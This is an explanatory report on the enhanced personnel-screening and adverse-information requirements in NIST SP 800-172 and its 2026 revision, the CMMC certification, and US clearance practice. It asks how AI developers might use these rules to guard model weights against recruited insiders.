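# Enhanced personnel screening and adverse-information rules in NIST SP 800-172, and whether AI developers could use them against recruited insiders

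## What personnel screening is meant to protect, and from whom

NIST Special Publication 800-172 is a US standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information that companies, universities and other outside organizations hold on their own computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes security standards for federal information systems, published it in February 2021 and replaced it with a revised edition in May 2026. Most of the standard deals with networks, devices and software, but two of the requirements in the 2021 edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues), concern people. The first calls for enhanced screening of individuals and periodic reassessment of their access. The second calls for protecting systems when damaging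 information about such an individual comes to light.

The requirements cover people because encryption, firewalls and login checks are designed to stop only those who lack permission to read a file. An employee with a valid account has that permission, so the system decrypts the file for them. A foreign intelligence service that cannot get through the defenses can therefore look for an employee to recruit.

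Technical measures offer some protection against such a person. SP 800-172 also includes dual authorization, which requires two qualified people to approve a critical command before it runs, and suggests rotating that duty to make collusion less likely. But an organization can realistically apply a two-person rule only to a limited set of actions. Someone has to read the data to work with it, and judging whether they are trustworthy requires assessing the person rather than the computer.

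### The information and the adversary

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard. A 2010 executive order set up a common program for it because agencies had marked such information inconsistently, protected some of it badly and restricted some of it needlessly. Contractors hold a lot of it because they process health-care data and security-clearance files for the government and develop its satellites and weapons systems.

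Information does not come under SP 800-172 merely by being CUI. It also has to concern a critical program or a high value asset. NIST leaves the meaning of "critical program" to each agency; the Defense Department uses the term for a program that significantly increases capability and mission effectiveness, or that extends the expected life of an essential system. A high value asset is federal information, or a federal information system, that meets at least one of three tests:

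- it is of high value to the government or to the government's adversaries;
- the agency that owns it could not carry out its primary mission in the expected time without it;
- it has a critical function in keeping the civilian side of the federal government secure and running.

Two documents in the same CUI category can thus need different levels of protection, depending mainly on who is likely to target them.

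The adversary NIST has in mind is the advanced persistent threat (APT), which Ross and colleagues define as an adversary with the expertise and resources to create its own opportunities through means that include cyber, physical and deceptive ones. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts when defenders resist. In practice, it is usually a state or a group working for one. Recruiting an employee fits this definition because it takes patience, money and some skill at deception, and the target's firewall does little to prevent it.

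SP 800-172 builds on SP 800-171, an older and more basic standard that covers CUI in outside organizations generally. According to Ross and colleagues, a second layer is needed because the basic requirements were not designed to deal with an APT. A firm under SP 800-172 has to meet the basic requirements as well as the enhanced ones that apply to it. The enhanced layer also assumes, more pessimistically, that the adversary may get in despite good defenses, so part of the task is to detect and contain it afterwards. The same pessimism seems appropriate for people. The public draft of the revised edition (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) in fact uses the word "system" for the people and processes that handle CUI as well as for the technology.

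### How the standard comes to bind a firm

SP 800-172 is a NIST catalogue of requirements that bind a firm only if a federal agency writes them into a contract, grant or other agreement. The agency must first judge that certain CUI concerns a critical program or high value asset, and NIST offers no guidance on how to make that judgment. The agency then selects requirements from the catalogue and fills in their blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, such as how often the firm must reassess its people. It also settles, in consultation with the firm, how far the requirements extend to subcontractors.

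Ross and colleagues (2021) do not expect agencies to select every requirement, so a contractor could work under SP 800-172 with no duty to rescreen its staff. Similarly, the general rules on CUI apply directly only to executive branch agencies and reach outside recipients through the agreements those recipients sign (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). In the revised edition of SP 800-172, Pillitteri and Ross (2026) still apply the requirements only when an agency has selected and required them.

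A firm can limit how much of its business these duties cover by moving the CUI in question onto designated machines, isolating those machines from the rest of its network, and applying the enhanced requirements only there. NIST describes this as a way to limit the scope to certain system components. It can also reduce screening, because the firm has fewer people to screen when fewer people can access those machines.

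The Defense Department built the most systematic way to impose SP 800-172 requirements by contract, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose highest level, Level 3, draws on a selection of them. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the program's second phase, due to start on November 10, and announced a comprehensive review. A companion memo directed contracting officers to remove Level 3 requirements from solicitations, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The objection was cost. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) recounts that some small and mid-sized suppliers had told Reuters that compliance ran into the hundreds of thousands of dollars and that they were reconsidering defense work. Their complaints were about the certification program as a whole and the wait for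 outside audits, not about personnel screening. The suspension leaves the NIST catalogue intact, and other agencies may still draw on it.

### Four kinds of insider, and when a check can reach them

Ross and colleagues define the insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. That definition covers very different people. The most important difference for screening is whether they have a link with a foreign state and, if so, when it began.

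Screening, also called vetting, means checking a person's background and trustworthiness before granting access. It can only find what has already happened. Rescreening repeats the check during employment, either at intervals or after a set event.

A *planted insider* is already working for a foreign service when he or she applies for the job. A check at hiring suits this case best because the link to the service already exists. Telephoning a university or comparing two documents may well expose an invented employer or a false identity. But a competent service knows what employers look at and can choose a candidate with a real degree, real references and a clean record. The check will then confirm those facts and miss the candidate's link to the service.

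A *recruited insider* is honest when hired, but a foreign state or another outsider later persuades, pays or coerces them, quite possibly because of the access the job gave them. Screening at hiring cannot detect a relationship that does not yet exist. It can at most find circumstances that might make recruitment easier, such as heavy debts or close relatives within reach of a foreign government, but a great many people in those circumstances will never betray anyone. Only later checks can detect the recruitment itself, and only through signs such as unexplained money, a concealed foreign contact or downloads that do not fit the employee's work.

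A *volunteer* approaches a foreign intelligence service unprompted, out of grievance, conviction or need of money. Colleagues therefore have no recruiter to notice, and loyal employees have no approach to report. A check at hiring has a small chance of finding a motive that predates the job. If the motive develops on the job, for example after a lost promotion or a quarrel with management, only a later check could find it.

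The *careless employee* is not disloyal, but sends a file to the wrong address or gives a password to a plausible caller. A background check can reveal little about this risk, though past security violations may be informative, both at hiring and later. Training and narrower access are probably better remedies. Carelessness still falls within personnel security as NIST understands it, which covers judgment, reliability and stability as well as loyalty.

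Rescreening at fixed intervals leaves gaps between checks. A firm that repeats its checks every January will not learn from them about a February recruitment for eleven months, whereas a colleague's report in March might reveal it at once. Adverse information is information that calls into question whether a person should keep access to sensitive data, such as an arrest, a concealed foreign contact, or a warning from the FBI. It may concern any of the four kinds of insider, and it may arrive at any time and without proof, so an organization needs a rule for what to do while it investigates whether the information is true.

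### Why a firm cannot simply obtain clearances

Security clearances are the established way for governments to do much of this. A clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. A company worried about espionage may not be able to rely on clearances alone to screen its engineers.

A private firm cannot grant its own staff security clearances or pay to have them cleared. A sponsor, usually an agency that wants the firm to do classified work, must start the process, and each employee must need access to classified information to do that work. The firm may then nominate employees, but the government investigates them and makes the decision. An engineer who works only on the company's own unclassified product is not eligible, however valuable that product may be to a foreign state. The company can screen such an engineer only with the records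 and legal powers available to an ordinary employer.

### Why the question arises for AI developers

The most valuable thing an AI developer could lose to an insider is probably its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable computers and software, whereas a competitor who steals many other industrial secrets, such as the drawings of a jet engine, still has to learn to manufacture the product. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Since copying leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice the theft.

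A Senate bill on GovInfo covers both the theft of model weights and attempts by foreign adversaries to get at AI systems through "insider threats" and "compromised personnel".

Most model weights appear to fall outside the category of information that NIST wrote SP 800-172 to protect. The definition in the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* excludes information that a body outside the executive branch keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or somebody created or held it for one. Weights that a company trains on its own account for commercial products would normally be excluded. There are likely exceptions, such as a model that a developer builds for an agency under contract. But the typical commercial model is not CUI, so the contracts that ordinarily require SP 800-172 do not cover it.

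Congress may have opened a second route with section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, and it lists model weights among the components to protect. The framework is to draw on the NIST 800 series and extend existing programs such as CMMC, and the department is to use the purchasing rules to make its AI contractors follow it. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to what national security systems have.

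It is much less clear whether any of this would lead to screening a developer's employees. The one item in section 1513 that mentions insider threats refers to the Defense Department's workforce, not its contractors', although a separate item on the theft of AI systems might let the department go further. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. And the department partly suspended CMMC, one of the programs the framework is supposed to extend, seven months after the act became law.

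For now, a developer that wanted these protections for its weights would usually have to adopt them voluntarily, which NIST expressly allows. Under a contract, the agency picks the requirements and can set the parameters, and the firm cannot drop a requirement on its own. A developer that adopts them voluntarily has to decide for itself which requirements to adopt, which employees count as having access, what "enhanced" screening consists of and how often to repeat it, and it may reverse any of these decisions later. It also has no government contract to point to if an employee objects to the check.

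## What the standard says, from the 2021 text to the 2026 revision

The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 has two personnel requirements, 3.9.1e and 3.9.2e, where the "e" marks an enhanced requirement. Each is a single sentence, accompanied by a short discussion and a line of labels for the effect the requirement should have on an adversary. Only the sentence is binding, and the discussion explains it. This matters because some duties a reader might expect, such as regular background checks on existing staff, are hard to find in the two sentences.

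### Enhanced screening and reassessment (3.9.1e)

Under 3.9.1e, a firm must conduct "organization-defined enhanced personnel screening" for individuals and "reassess individual positions and access to CUI" at an organization-defined frequency. SP 800-172 specifies neither the content of the screening nor the interval between reassessments, which are probably the two things a firm would most want to know.

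Almost anything could go into the first blank. The discussion ties the extent of vetting to the risk a person's position and access could create, but its only example of enhanced screening is "additional background checks". "Additional" presumably means beyond the screening that SP 800-171 already requires before anyone gets access to CUI. Agencies may also use contracts to extend all or part of the government's own vetting processes to people at outside organizations. Agencies might therefore fill the blank with anything from one more criminal records search to something close to a federal background investigation.

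The second blank sets how often the firm must reassess positions and access, not how often it must rescreen people. If an agency selects 3.9.1e and writes in "annually", then on a literal reading the firm must ask once a year whether each job still needs CUI and whether the person in it should still have access. It could do that with a list of accounts, without taking a fresh look at anyone's record. The review would still be worth doing, since an engineer who changed teams two years ago and kept the old permissions is a needless risk.

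The discussion gives some support to a broader reading, because it refers to "personnel reassessment activities" that reflect the criteria for the level of access a position requires. If those criteria include trustworthiness, a firm can hardly reapply them without looking at the person again. The wording does not settle the matter, so an agency that wants repeat checks would do better to write them into the first blank, for example as a criminal-records search before access and every two years afterwards.

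NIST takes its labels for adversary effects from SP 800-160 Volume 2, its guide to building systems that keep working under attack. It labels 3.9.1e "Preclude (Expunge)" and "Impede (Exert)". "Expunge" means removing something harmful or suspect from the system, here presumably a person who should no longer have access. "Exert" means making the adversary spend more effort, as when a foreign service has to find a recruit who can pass a stricter check. The labels describe what the requirement should achieve, but neither the requirement nor its discussion measures how much harder screening makes recruitment.

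### Responding to adverse information (3.9.2e)

Under 3.9.2e, a firm must protect its systems "if adverse information develops or is obtained" about individuals with access to CUI. In the discussion, Ross and colleagues limit this to information that casts doubt on whether the person should keep access to systems containing CUI. They give two examples of how the firm can protect the CUI "while the adverse information is resolved". It can block or limit the person's further access, and it can audit the person's past actions.

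That last phrase makes the response provisional, so a firm can act before it establishes that an allegation is true, and it does not have to dismiss anyone. This suits suspected espionage, where the first sign is likely to be ambiguous and a full inquiry may take weeks.

The two example responses also cover different periods. Limiting access prevents future copying, while an audit may reveal copying that has already happened. If an AI developer learned in June that an engineer had been recruited in February, it would need both, because disabling the engineer's account in June would not reveal that the engineer had copied model weights in April.

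Requirement 3.9.2e has no blanks in which an agency that selects it could set a deadline, a list of triggers or a minimum response. By contrast, requirement 3.6.2e has a blank for how quickly a firm must be able to deploy a cyber incident response team. The *CMMC Assessment Guide* (2024), which explains Level 3 of the Defense Department's certification program, fills that blank with 24 hours. A firm that takes three weeks to restrict a suspected employee might be failing to "ensure" protection under 3.9.2e, but it has missed no stated deadline. The requirement also does not specify who resolves the adverse information, how good the evidence must be, or what happens to an employee whom the inquiry clears.

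NIST labels 3.9.2e "Limit (Reduce)", meaning that it reduces the damage from an attack that happens. NIST places both personnel requirements under "damage-limiting operations" rather than "penetration-resistant architecture", its strategy for keeping the adversary out. This seems the right category for recruited insiders, since they are already inside the organization when they are recruited.

### Whether a firm must look for adverse information

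The practical value of 3.9.2e depends heavily on whether it requires a firm to look for adverse information or only to respond when some turns up. The text supports the second reading much more strongly.

The duty to protect systems begins "if" the information develops or is obtained, and the sentence does not require the firm to seek it. The information develops by itself in this wording, and a firm can obtain a police report simply because the police send one. One could still argue that "obtained" implies effort, and that investigators say "developing" information when they mean gathering it.

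Under requirement 3.11.2e of the same edition, firms must conduct threat hunting, at a set frequency or after a set event, "to search for indicators of compromise" in their systems. The requirement's labels for adversary effects include "Expose (Detect, Scrutinize)". Neither personnel requirement has an "Expose" label. If NIST had meant 3.9.2e as a way of finding recruited insiders, it would probably have listed some effect on detection.

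When an agency selects 3.9.2e alone, the requirement does not create a duty to search for adverse information. The best argument against this reading is that a duty to respond means little if nothing can trigger it. A firm with no reporting channel, repeat checks or log reviews could go for years without receiving adverse information, and would then have nothing to do under 3.9.2e. The requirements 3.9.1e and 3.9.2e may therefore belong together, with screening and reassessment under the first producing some of the information that the second governs. This is a good reason for an agency to select both.

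### How an assessor judges compliance

NIST published a companion document, SP 800-172A, that breaks each requirement into statements an assessor can find true or false. For 3.9.2e, Ross, Pillitteri and Dempsey (2022), in *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, set four objectives. The assessor determines whether:

- the firm has identified the individuals with access to CUI;
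- it has defined adverse information about them;
- it has identified the organizational systems to which they have access;
- it has mechanisms in place to protect those systems if adverse information develops or is obtained.

None of the four covers where the information comes from or whether the firm collects any, which supports the narrower reading of the requirement. A firm can meet the first three with two lists and a written definition. The fourth requires mechanisms to be "in place", so a firm that has never had a case can still pass. That is reasonable for a small contractor that has had nothing to report. But a firm could also pass if it has had no cases because nobody knows where to report one.

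For 3.9.1e, the assessor first checks that somebody has filled in the two blanks. The remaining objectives are that the firm has identified the individuals who need enhanced screening and the positions that need access to CUI, conducts the screening, and reassesses positions and access at the set frequency. The periodic reassessment again covers only positions and access, so an assessor could mark this objective as met even if no employee had undergone a second background check.

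Assessors examine documents, interview people and test processes. For 3.9.2e, Ross and colleagues suggest examining the personnel security policy, the records of screened personnel and any list of individuals who pose an increased risk. They also suggest interviewing the people responsible for personnel security, information security and screening. The procedures for 3.9.1e mention screening developers, so the people who build a system may need screening as well as those who use the data in it. Assessors select from these lists, and the customer can ask for more or less depth. An assessor could trace one real case from the first report to its resolution, but the objectives don't require it.

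NIST withdrew these procedures on May 13, 2026, when it published a replacement, *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). The withdrawn procedures remain relevant to defense contractors because, under the CMMC guide, assessors are to use the March 2022 version.

### What defense certification kept

The Defense Department put 24 requirements from the 2021 edition into CMMC Level 3. Only one of them, 3.9.2e, concerns personnel security. The department left out 3.9.1e. In the guide's introduction, DoD describes Level 3 as "selected security requirements" with department-approved parameters and gives no reason for the selection. It may have left out 3.9.1e because adopting it would have meant filling in its blanks, and so deciding what enhanced screening means for the staff of every Level 3 contractor. 3.9.2e has no blanks,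 so the department could adopt it as it stood.

Level 3 certification therefore requires a contractor to be ready to respond to adverse information about its people, but not to screen them more thoroughly than the basic standard requires. If enhanced screening is meant to supply some of that information, the department dropped one source of it while keeping the requirement to respond.

The guide fills some of the gaps in NIST's text. It takes its definition from a 2020 letter by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors with security clearances. The letter defines adverse information as "any information that negatively reflects the integrity or character of an individual". This is broader than NIST's discussion, which requires that the information call the person's continued access into question. The guide narrows the definition somewhat by adding that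 the information relates to the person's ability to safeguard sensitive information.

The standard's examples are mostly mundane. Adverse information may be a report that someone sent sensitive information outside the organization or used unapproved software against company policy. A firm may learn of it through police reports, reported violations of company policies (including social media posts that directly violate them), or the suspension or revocation of a Defense Department clearance. Screening for these things would probably turn up more carelessness than espionage, particularly at a software company, where engineers may install unapproved tools quite often. Sending files outside could be a sign of recruitment, but the examples don't include concealed foreign contacts or unexplained money, and a firm worried about a foreign state would have to add those itself.

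The guide also gives an example in which a manager learns that an employee has a shoplifting conviction and reports it to human resources, which verifies it with a criminal background check. The manager then monitors the employee's access more closely for a pattern consistent with an insider threat. The manager and human resources stay in contact during the investigation so that the manager can take stronger action if necessary, such as removing the employee's access to the firm's systems.

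The case begins with "You learn that", with no explanation of how the manager learned it. The background check comes afterwards, to confirm what the firm already knows. DoD recommends examining logs for attempts at unauthorized actions, but as part of the response. So under the guide, adverse information may start a search, but the guide doesn't call for a search to find that information in the first place.

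Shoplifting is also a convenient example, because a conviction is a public fact that one records search can confirm. The guide has no example of information that is much harder to verify, such as a colleague's suspicion that an engineer is taking money from a foreign company. Its only suggested question for the assessor is whether the organization defines the protection mechanisms it will use.

The guide does not have the force of law, but it matters in practice because only the department's own assessment center conducts Level 3 assessments. A contractor may assess itself in preparation, but the result does not count toward certification.

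### The 2025 draft and the 2026 edition

The final public draft of the new edition, dated September 29, 2025, marks both personnel requirements as withdrawn. According to Ross and colleagues, requirement 03.09.01 of the basic standard, SP 800-171, addresses the subject of 3.9.1e, while 03.01.01 and 03.09.01 together address that of 3.9.2e. Their summary of changes mentions the removal of "outdated and redundant" requirements in general. Comparing the texts can show whether the basic standard now covers what the two withdrawn requirements did.

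The basic standard had changed in the meantime. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), which is Revision 3 of SP 800-171, requires a firm under 03.09.01 to screen individuals before authorizing access to the system, and to rescreen them according to "organization-defined conditions requiring rescreening". This wording makes clear that the firm must repeat the screening of the person, a point on which 3.9.1e was ambiguous. The requirement also applies to more firms, since SP 800-171 covers CUI generally.

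03.09.01 comes from PS-3, a control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of safeguards for federal systems. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, reproduces the whole family of personnel controls on its page *Personnel Security (PS)*. PS-3 has the same two parts as 03.09.01, but its blank covers both the conditions for rescreening and, where those conditions call for it, the frequency. The blank in SP 800-171 covers only the conditions. The passage of two years could presumably be a condition, so the difference may not matter much.

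The revision does, however, drop the word "enhanced" and with it the explicit requirement that people with access to the most heavily targeted information undergo more than the ordinary check. An agency could still ask for more in a contract, but it could no longer take that requirement from the catalogue.

The replacement for 3.9.2e is less exact. Under requirement 03.01.01, on account management, firms must disable accounts when they discover significant risks associated with individuals. This is a higher threshold than in the 2021 text, which required some protective action, even one as mild as an audit, when information merely called a person's access into question. A firm that hears a plausible but unconfirmed story about an engineer has arguably not yet discovered a significant risk. It could cover the gap by making adverse information a condition for rescreening under 03.09.01, but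 it is not required to.

The draft adds two personnel requirements. Under 03.09.03E, a firm must have people sign access agreements before they get access to CUI, and sign again when the agreements change or at a set frequency. These include nondisclosure agreements, acceptable use agreements, rules of behavior and conflict-of-interest agreements. Under 03.09.04E, a firm must verify that people who use a system holding CUI meet organization-defined citizenship requirements. According to the discussion, an organization may decide that access to CUI connected with a high value asset or critical program requires US citizenship. Whether a private employer may lawfully impose such a rule on its own is a separate question.

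Ross and colleagues place both additions under penetration-resistant architecture, with the effect "Preclude (Preempt)", whereas the two withdrawn requirements were under damage limitation. So in the draft, the enhanced personnel requirements concentrate on conditions for access, while the response to someone who becomes a risk after getting access moves to the basic standard.

This is not an obvious improvement against recruited insiders. A citizen can be bribed, and an engineer who has agreed to steal files will also be willing to sign an agreement. The agreements may still be useful afterwards, because a broken written promise is easier to establish than disloyalty. An employee who signed a conflict-of-interest agreement and concealed a foreign consultancy, for example, has broken a specific promise.

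NIST took comments on the draft until January 16, 2026, two months longer than first planned, and issued the final edition on May 13. Its announcement lists expanded requirements on access controls, network segmentation, asset management and supply chain security among the key changes. The announcement does not mention personnel security, so it does not show whether the draft's withdrawals and additions survived unchanged. They are best treated as what NIST proposed in September 2025. A firm that needs the current wording should use the PDF of the final edition, which Ross and colleagues designate as authoritative over the other formats.

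The new edition did not change what CMMC requires. DARPA (2026), the Defense Department's research agency, notes in January training slides that CMMC uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171 and has not implemented Revision 3. Revision 2 requires screening before access and has no rescreening clause. The law firm Wiley explains in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) that the new SP 800-172 does not immediately apply to contractors and that CMMC Level 3 draws on an earlier version. Wiley calls that version "Revision 2", but it is the 2021 edition. NIST skipped Revisions 1 and 2 of SP 800-172 so that its numbering would match that of SP 800-171.

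A contractor working to CMMC Level 3 therefore has no duty to rescreen anybody under either document. The rescreening clause is in the newer basic standard, which does not apply to the contractor, and the department left the older enhanced standard's requirement for enhanced screening out of Level 3. The department intends further rulemaking to update CMMC, according to Wiley.

### How a firm with 200 people might fill in the blanks

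Suppose an AI developer has 200 people who can access its model weights, and it voluntarily adopts both 2021 requirements. The entries below are invented, and employment law may restrict some of the checks.

| What the firm must decide | The firm's entry | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 200 named people, including storage administrators, security staff and outside technicians | A list of people, positions and the systems they can reach |
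| Enhanced screening | Confirm identity, degrees and past jobs at the source; search criminal records; obtain a declaration of outside work and foreign funding; repeat every two years | A written definition, and records showing that the firm carried it out |
| Reassessment of positions and access | Every six months | Dated reviews at that interval |
| Adverse information | An arrest for theft or fraud, undeclared outside pay, unexplained copying of weights, or a warning from the FBI | A written definition |
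| First response | Remove copying rights the same day; review 90 days of logs; decide on access within ten working days | A working mechanism, and staff who can explain it |

Repeating the checks every two years means about 100 a year. The firm has to write the two-year interval into its definition of enhanced screening, because the reassessment clause alone would not clearly require it. The firm also sets the deadlines in the last row, since 3.9.2e has none.

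Suppose that in March a colleague reports an engineer's undeclared consultancy for a foreign company. The security team removes the engineer's ability to copy weights that afternoon and reviews the logs since December. Human resources asks the engineer about the work and obtains the contract. The consultancy turns out to be a small teaching job that the engineer had forgotten to declare. On the eighth day the firm restores full access and has the engineer correct the declaration.

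An assessor visiting in June could examine the policy, the screening records and the list of people with access, and interview the staff who handled the report. If the assessor asked for an example, this case would show that the mechanism works.

The assessor would have no objective for judging whether the teaching job was really a cover, whether the engineer was treated fairly, or whether another of the 200 was selling weights unnoticed. The objectives also don't test how well the chosen checks find recruited insiders. Because the firm adopted the requirements voluntarily, there would be no assessment unless it did one itself or hired someone to do it.

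A less conscientious firm could meet the same objectives by doing much less. It might define enhanced screening as one extra criminal-records search at hiring, reassess access every five years, count only felony convictions as adverse information, and let a manager ask the IT department to disable an account. The firm would then have something to show for each item on the assessor's list. A demanding assessor might still object, because the discussion in the 2021 edition calls for vetting in proportion to risk. Under a contract, the agency could prevent the worst of this by filling in the two blanks of 3.9.1e itself. The definition of adverse information is not one of those blanks, so the agency would have to add a contract term or rely on guidance such as the CMMC guide, whose definition covers more than felonies.

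If the first firm worked to SP 800-171 Revision 3 instead, it would have to specify the conditions that require rescreening. These could include the passage of two years, a transfer to a team with access to the weights, and any adverse information the firm receives. The firm would then have to screen the engineer again after the colleague's report in March, which neither of the 2021 requirements clearly obliges it to do.

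## How government clearances do the same job, and what their records show

The US government's clearance system has rules for most of what SP 800-172 leaves unspecified: what to check, how to weigh the results, when to check again, and how an employee under suspicion can respond. A company cannot put its own engineers through this system, but it can copy parts of it. The system is also probably the best public source of figures on rescreening, because it is so large. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that about 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or for sensitive positions in October 2022.

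### From sponsorship to investigation

Before a contractor's employee can be cleared, the company itself must be sponsored for clearance, either by an agency awarding it classified work or by a prime contractor hiring it as a subcontractor. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rule for contractors that hold classified information (32 CFR Part 117), calls the company's clearance a facility clearance. Reviewers check, among other things, whether a foreign owner could direct the company's decisions. The clearance depends on a continuing government need. When that need ends, the company or the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can terminate their security agreement with 30 days' notice.

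An employee who needs access then fills in a questionnaire, the SF-86 or its successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. It asks about homes, jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, arrests and drug use, mostly over the past seven to ten years. The employee also signs releases that let investigators obtain records. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

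DCSA does about 95% of the government's background investigations. Investigators may look at a person's finances, travel and foreign contacts, and may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, as a former intelligence official explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph.

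Many people start work before their vetting is finished. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that answers to the President for vetting reform, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80% of workers do not have to wait for a final decision. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies had sent in data the quarter before. DCSA (2025) reports about 91,200 interim determinations for contractors' staff in fiscal year 2025. The government therefore accepts some of the same risk as a private employer that lets a new engineer start before all their references have replied.

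### The 13 guidelines and the whole person

Investigators collect the facts and adjudicators evaluate them. Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in June 2017, gives adjudicators 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each describes a concern and lists facts that could raise or mitigate it.

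Under the directive, adjudicators judge the "whole person" rather than adding up points. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, their motive, whether they have changed, and whether someone could use the conduct to pressure them. Adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, so a person can lose a clearance without anyone proving that they did something disloyal.

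The guideline on foreign influence is the most relevant to recruitment. It covers relatives, friends, business partners and property abroad that could divide someone's loyalties or give a foreign government leverage. Under it, adjudicators should consider which country is involved. For example, an engineer's parents might live in a country whose intelligence service regularly targets Americans. The engineer has done nothing wrong, but the parents are a possible means of coercion. Long-standing ties to the United States, infrequent contact and prompt reporting can all count in the engineer's favor. The guideline also covers unauthorized association with suspected foreign intelligence officers, which is much closer to evidence of recruitment than having parents in such a country.

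Foreign preference is about what a person does, such as taking a job with a foreign government or hiding a foreign passport. Dual citizenship does not disqualify anyone unless there is a conflict with US interests or an attempt at concealment.

Under the directive's financial guideline, heavy debt is a concern because it may tempt a person to raise money illegally. Wealth that known income cannot explain is also a concern because it may come from crime, including espionage. Debt counts for less if it came from illness, divorce or a lost job and the person has dealt with it responsibly.

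An employer copying the guidelines would probably benefit more from looking for unexplained wealth and hidden contacts than from asking about debts and parents abroad, because most people with debts or parents abroad will never be recruited. The employer would also run less legal risk, because counting an employee's relatives abroad against them comes close to judging them by national origin.

### Appeals, and what the courts will not review

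If adjudicators cannot find in favor of a contractor's employee, the Defense Department issues a statement of reasons setting out the facts and guidelines at issue. The employee may answer in writing and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, with a lawyer, witnesses and cross-examination. The government has to produce evidence for any fact the employee disputes, but the employee has to persuade the judge that granting the clearance is safe. Either side can then appeal to a board that looks for errors in the judge's decision but does not rehear the case.

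This process is fairly generous, but it stays almost entirely within the executive branch. The Supreme Court case *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose earlier convictions and his past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal.

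The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review the substance of the Navy's decision. The board could still review whether the Navy had in fact denied the clearance, whether the Navy had followed its own procedures, and whether it could have moved Egan to another job. The majority reasoned mainly that a clearance is a prediction about future behavior, and that an outside body is poorly placed to decide how much risk of error the country should accept. It also reasoned that the Constitution makes the President responsible for protecting the information that clearances protect.

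*Egan* has limits. The Supreme Court let a constitutional claim against the CIA go forward the same year, in *Webster v. Doe*. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a federal appeals court left open a discrimination claim against officials who knowingly pass on false allegations. But lower courts have generally refused to decide whether an adjudicator judged someone's trustworthiness correctly.

Private employers get no such deference. They may not need it to dismiss someone, because most American employees work at will and their employers do not have to prove disloyalty. But if a dismissed engineer claims that the security concern was a pretext for discrimination, a court can examine the employer's evidence and its treatment of other staff with similar records. The Navy did not have to defend its judgment of Egan even to a specialist board, but an AI developer that removed an engineer over a vague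 suspicion might have to explain the decision to a jury.

### What cleared people and their employers must report

People with clearances have reporting duties for as long as they have access. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 requires them to report, among other things, arrests, serious debt problems, close relationships with foreign nationals, and contact with anyone they know or suspect to be working for a foreign intelligence service. They also need approval before private foreign travel. People at the Top Secret level must also report foreign bank accounts and property, as well as unusual gains of $10,000 or more. The directive also calls for reports about colleagues, so a cleared engineer should report a teammate's unexplained affluence.

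The 2020 rule extended these duties to all contractor staff with clearances. Recruited insiders will not report themselves, but the rule makes the concealment itself a violation. If a cleared employee meets a foreign contact abroad and doesn't report it, a travel record or a colleague's remark can be enough to show the breach.

Part 117 requires the company itself to report adverse information about its cleared employees to the government, but the company should not pass on mere rumor. The definition of adverse information is broad and close to the one the CMMC guide borrows. The company must report suspected espionage to the FBI as well. Contractors must also run an insider threat program that gathers and reports relevant information. Part 117 thus requires companies to look for warning signs, a requirement that is hard to find in 3.9.2e.

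It also relieves the company of the hardest decision, which is whether a suspected employee keeps access. A contractor that hears of an engineer's undeclared foreign income reports it, and government investigators with access to other records look into it. A developer that adopts SP 800-172 voluntarily can report its suspicion to the FBI, but it still has to make the access decision itself.

### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

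For decades the government rescreened clearance holders at fixed intervals. Jones explains in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a recruitment site's blog, that as of 2017 a backlog had stretched the intervals to ten years for Secret clearances and six for Top Secret. If an arrest is equally likely at any point in the cycle, the average wait until the next reinvestigation is half the interval, or five years for Secret and three for Top Secret.

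Continuous vetting replaces most of that wait with automated checks of government and commercial records. William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, told Stars and Stripes (2021) that a drunk-driving charge would "come in the next day". The record types in DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* are:

- terrorism;
- foreign travel;
- financial activity;
- criminal activity;
- credit;
- public records;
- eligibility, meaning the person's existing clearance status.

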